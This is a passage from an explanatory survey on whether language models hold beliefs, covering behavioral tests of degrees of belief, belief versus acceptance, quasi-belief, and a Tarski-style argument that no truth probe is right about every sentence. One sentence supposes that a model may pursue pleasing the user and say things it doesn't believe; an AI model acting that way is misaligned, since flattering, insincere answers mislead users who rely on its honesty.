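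These are the most direct results on the four requirements, but some are stronger evidence of belief than others. Consistency after training on many subjects is weaker evidence of a shared representation than success on a subject left out of training. Steering can change behavior without changing a belief, as it did when Marks and Tegmark steered along a direction for probable text. Moderate coherence is hard to count for or against belief, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold.

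### Belief as a pattern in behavior

The four requirements treat a belief as an internal state that researchers can locate, but interpretationists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, do not require such a state. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, this view holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is sufficiently complex and they best explain it. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because taking an umbrella is a sign that someone expects rain only if they want to stay dry. If interpretationists are right, neither finding a truth direction nor failing to find one would settle whether a model has beliefs.

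Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, that one degree of belief should predict all its answers and decisions about the patient. The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease
- judging from a transcript whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
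- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result

For each case, they asked for 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings of how likely the event was, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came with instructions about when to act, given as a probability threshold, a penalty for each kind of error, or a bet that gains r points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. Someone maximizing expected points should take the bet when the probability of the event is above 1/(r + 1), which is one third when r = 2. The thresholds and penalties were matched to the bets, so the same belief should lead to the same decision in all three formats.

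Smolin and Wilder represent the degree of belief as an unobserved number z between 0 and 1. For decision j, they assume that

logit P(act) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula requires β_j to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Suppose β_j is 2 and the model's threshold is one third. The model then acts half the time when z is one third, 80% of the time when z is 0.5, and 20% of the time when z is 0.2. The formula's simplicity matters because a single number could encode any behavior if it could affect the outputs arbitrarily.

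The researchers estimated z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second unobserved number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the most capable models, predictions of decisions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula without one of the three areas or one of the three kinds of instruction. The model's stated probability was also a good measure of z. In the best models, it retained more than 90% of the predictive performance on its own.

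Weaker models often needed a higher z to act when the decision was framed as a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, because their decisions still varied systematically with a single number. Their inconsistency may come from how they turn beliefs into actions.

This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict what they do, at least in one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. It doesn't show where in the model the belief is, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. But their method gives researchers a better target for probes. An activation that tracked z, and that changed all 16 outputs when researchers altered it, would be a stronger candidate for a belief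 than one that only separates true sentences from false ones.

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether beliefs belong to a model or to a particular conversation. They had two models each reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before them. Estimates of z from one piece of reasoning still predicted decisions made after another, though usually less well. So a model's runs seem to share some beliefs through its weights and form others during reasoning.

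### Inner states and dispositions to act

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that readings from activations need support from behavior across many situations. They worry mainly that a probe could detect acceptance instead of belief. Accepting a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, means treating it as settled for some purpose. Throughout a trial, a lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Accepted claims guide action, can concern any subject and have to be fairly consistent, so they could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

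A probe fitted to true and false sentences cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. This is more a problem with the usual datasets than with probing itself, since researchers could record activations while changing the evidence and the stakes separately. Smolin and Wilder found that one value of z predicted decisions at four levels of stakes. A representation that likewise stayed the same across those levels, but changed with the patient's test results, would look more like belief than acceptance.

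Friedman and Duede also discuss theories in which beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different beliefs. If models' beliefs are fragmented in this way, a probe whose readings change with the context may be working correctly, even though the readings seem incoherent.

Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. For representations, they take five conditions from philosophical theories: internal states should carry information about the world, cause behavior, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five. Probes and interventions provide evidence for the first two. For structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, after seeing names for reds matched with numerical color values, could predict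 the values for blues. Training is the selection process, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error much as evolution keeps useful traits.

Goldstein and Levinstein are not certain that models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents divide a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. This behavior is easy to explain with beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the task. But the user supplies the goal, and a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

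Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied answers, and the model may sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The effect of reasoning in Smolin and Wilder's study partly supports the first reply, but the overlap between runs suggests that these agents would share many of their beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of action open.

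In a 2025 manuscript, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets much of this dispute aside with the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief, even if the system has no real beliefs or experience. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that capable models have quasi-beliefs.

A model's quasi-beliefs can differ from what a probe finds, as they did in the model fine-tuned to play Darwin. Its answers in character are enough to attribute to it a quasi-belief in the ether, but it usually gave up such claims when challenged, which fits the probe's result better than the role. The two kinds of evidence therefore help predict different things.

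### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can capture truth in general, whatever the model believes. The argument follows the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a predicate that is correct about the truth of all its own sentences. English can describe a probe, so it is possible to give the model this sentence:

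"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the probe returns FALSE, the sentence describes the result correctly, so it is true and the probe is wrong. If the probe returns TRUE, the sentence describes the result incorrectly, so it is false and the probe is wrong again. The argument applies to any method that labels every English sentence true or false, including nonlinear probes, even though the title refers to directions.

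The result involves no contradiction, although Jansma calls it a paradox. Whether the sentence is true depends on what the probe returned, which anyone can look up. In contrast, nothing outside the classic liar sentence, "This sentence is false", determines whether it is true. Jansma's sentence implies only that every such probe makes at least one mistake.

Jansma also tested the argument on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, fitted to 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly and gave an accurate score to "This sentence is written in English", so it could handle some self-reference. Its scores for sentences like the one above followed no clear pattern. This result adds little to the proof, since either verdict would have been wrong.

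A probe that returns any number from 0 to 1 still cannot score every sentence correctly. It can give "This sentence is not true" a score of 0.5, since the score x must equal 1 − x. But no score works for "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5". If the score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and if the score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0.

The argument therefore rules out a probe that is right about every English sentence, including sentences about its own output. It still allows a probe that is right about every sentence whose truth doesn't depend on that output, such as "Paris is in France." Tarski's theorem similarly allows a complete definition of truth for one language if the definition is written in a richer language. Jansma agrees that truth probes can be useful and notes that similar limits have not seriously held back mathematics.

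The argument also doesn't show that models lack beliefs, because people face the same difficulty. The sentence "Jansma does not believe this sentence" is false if Jansma believes it and true if Jansma doesn't. Jansma must therefore either believe a falsehood or fail to believe a truth, but can still have beliefs.

For ordinary facts, a probe is limited much more by what the model has learned than by self-reference. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, and the answer doesn't depend on any probe. But no probe can find that answer in a model's activations, because nothing in the training data could have revealed it.
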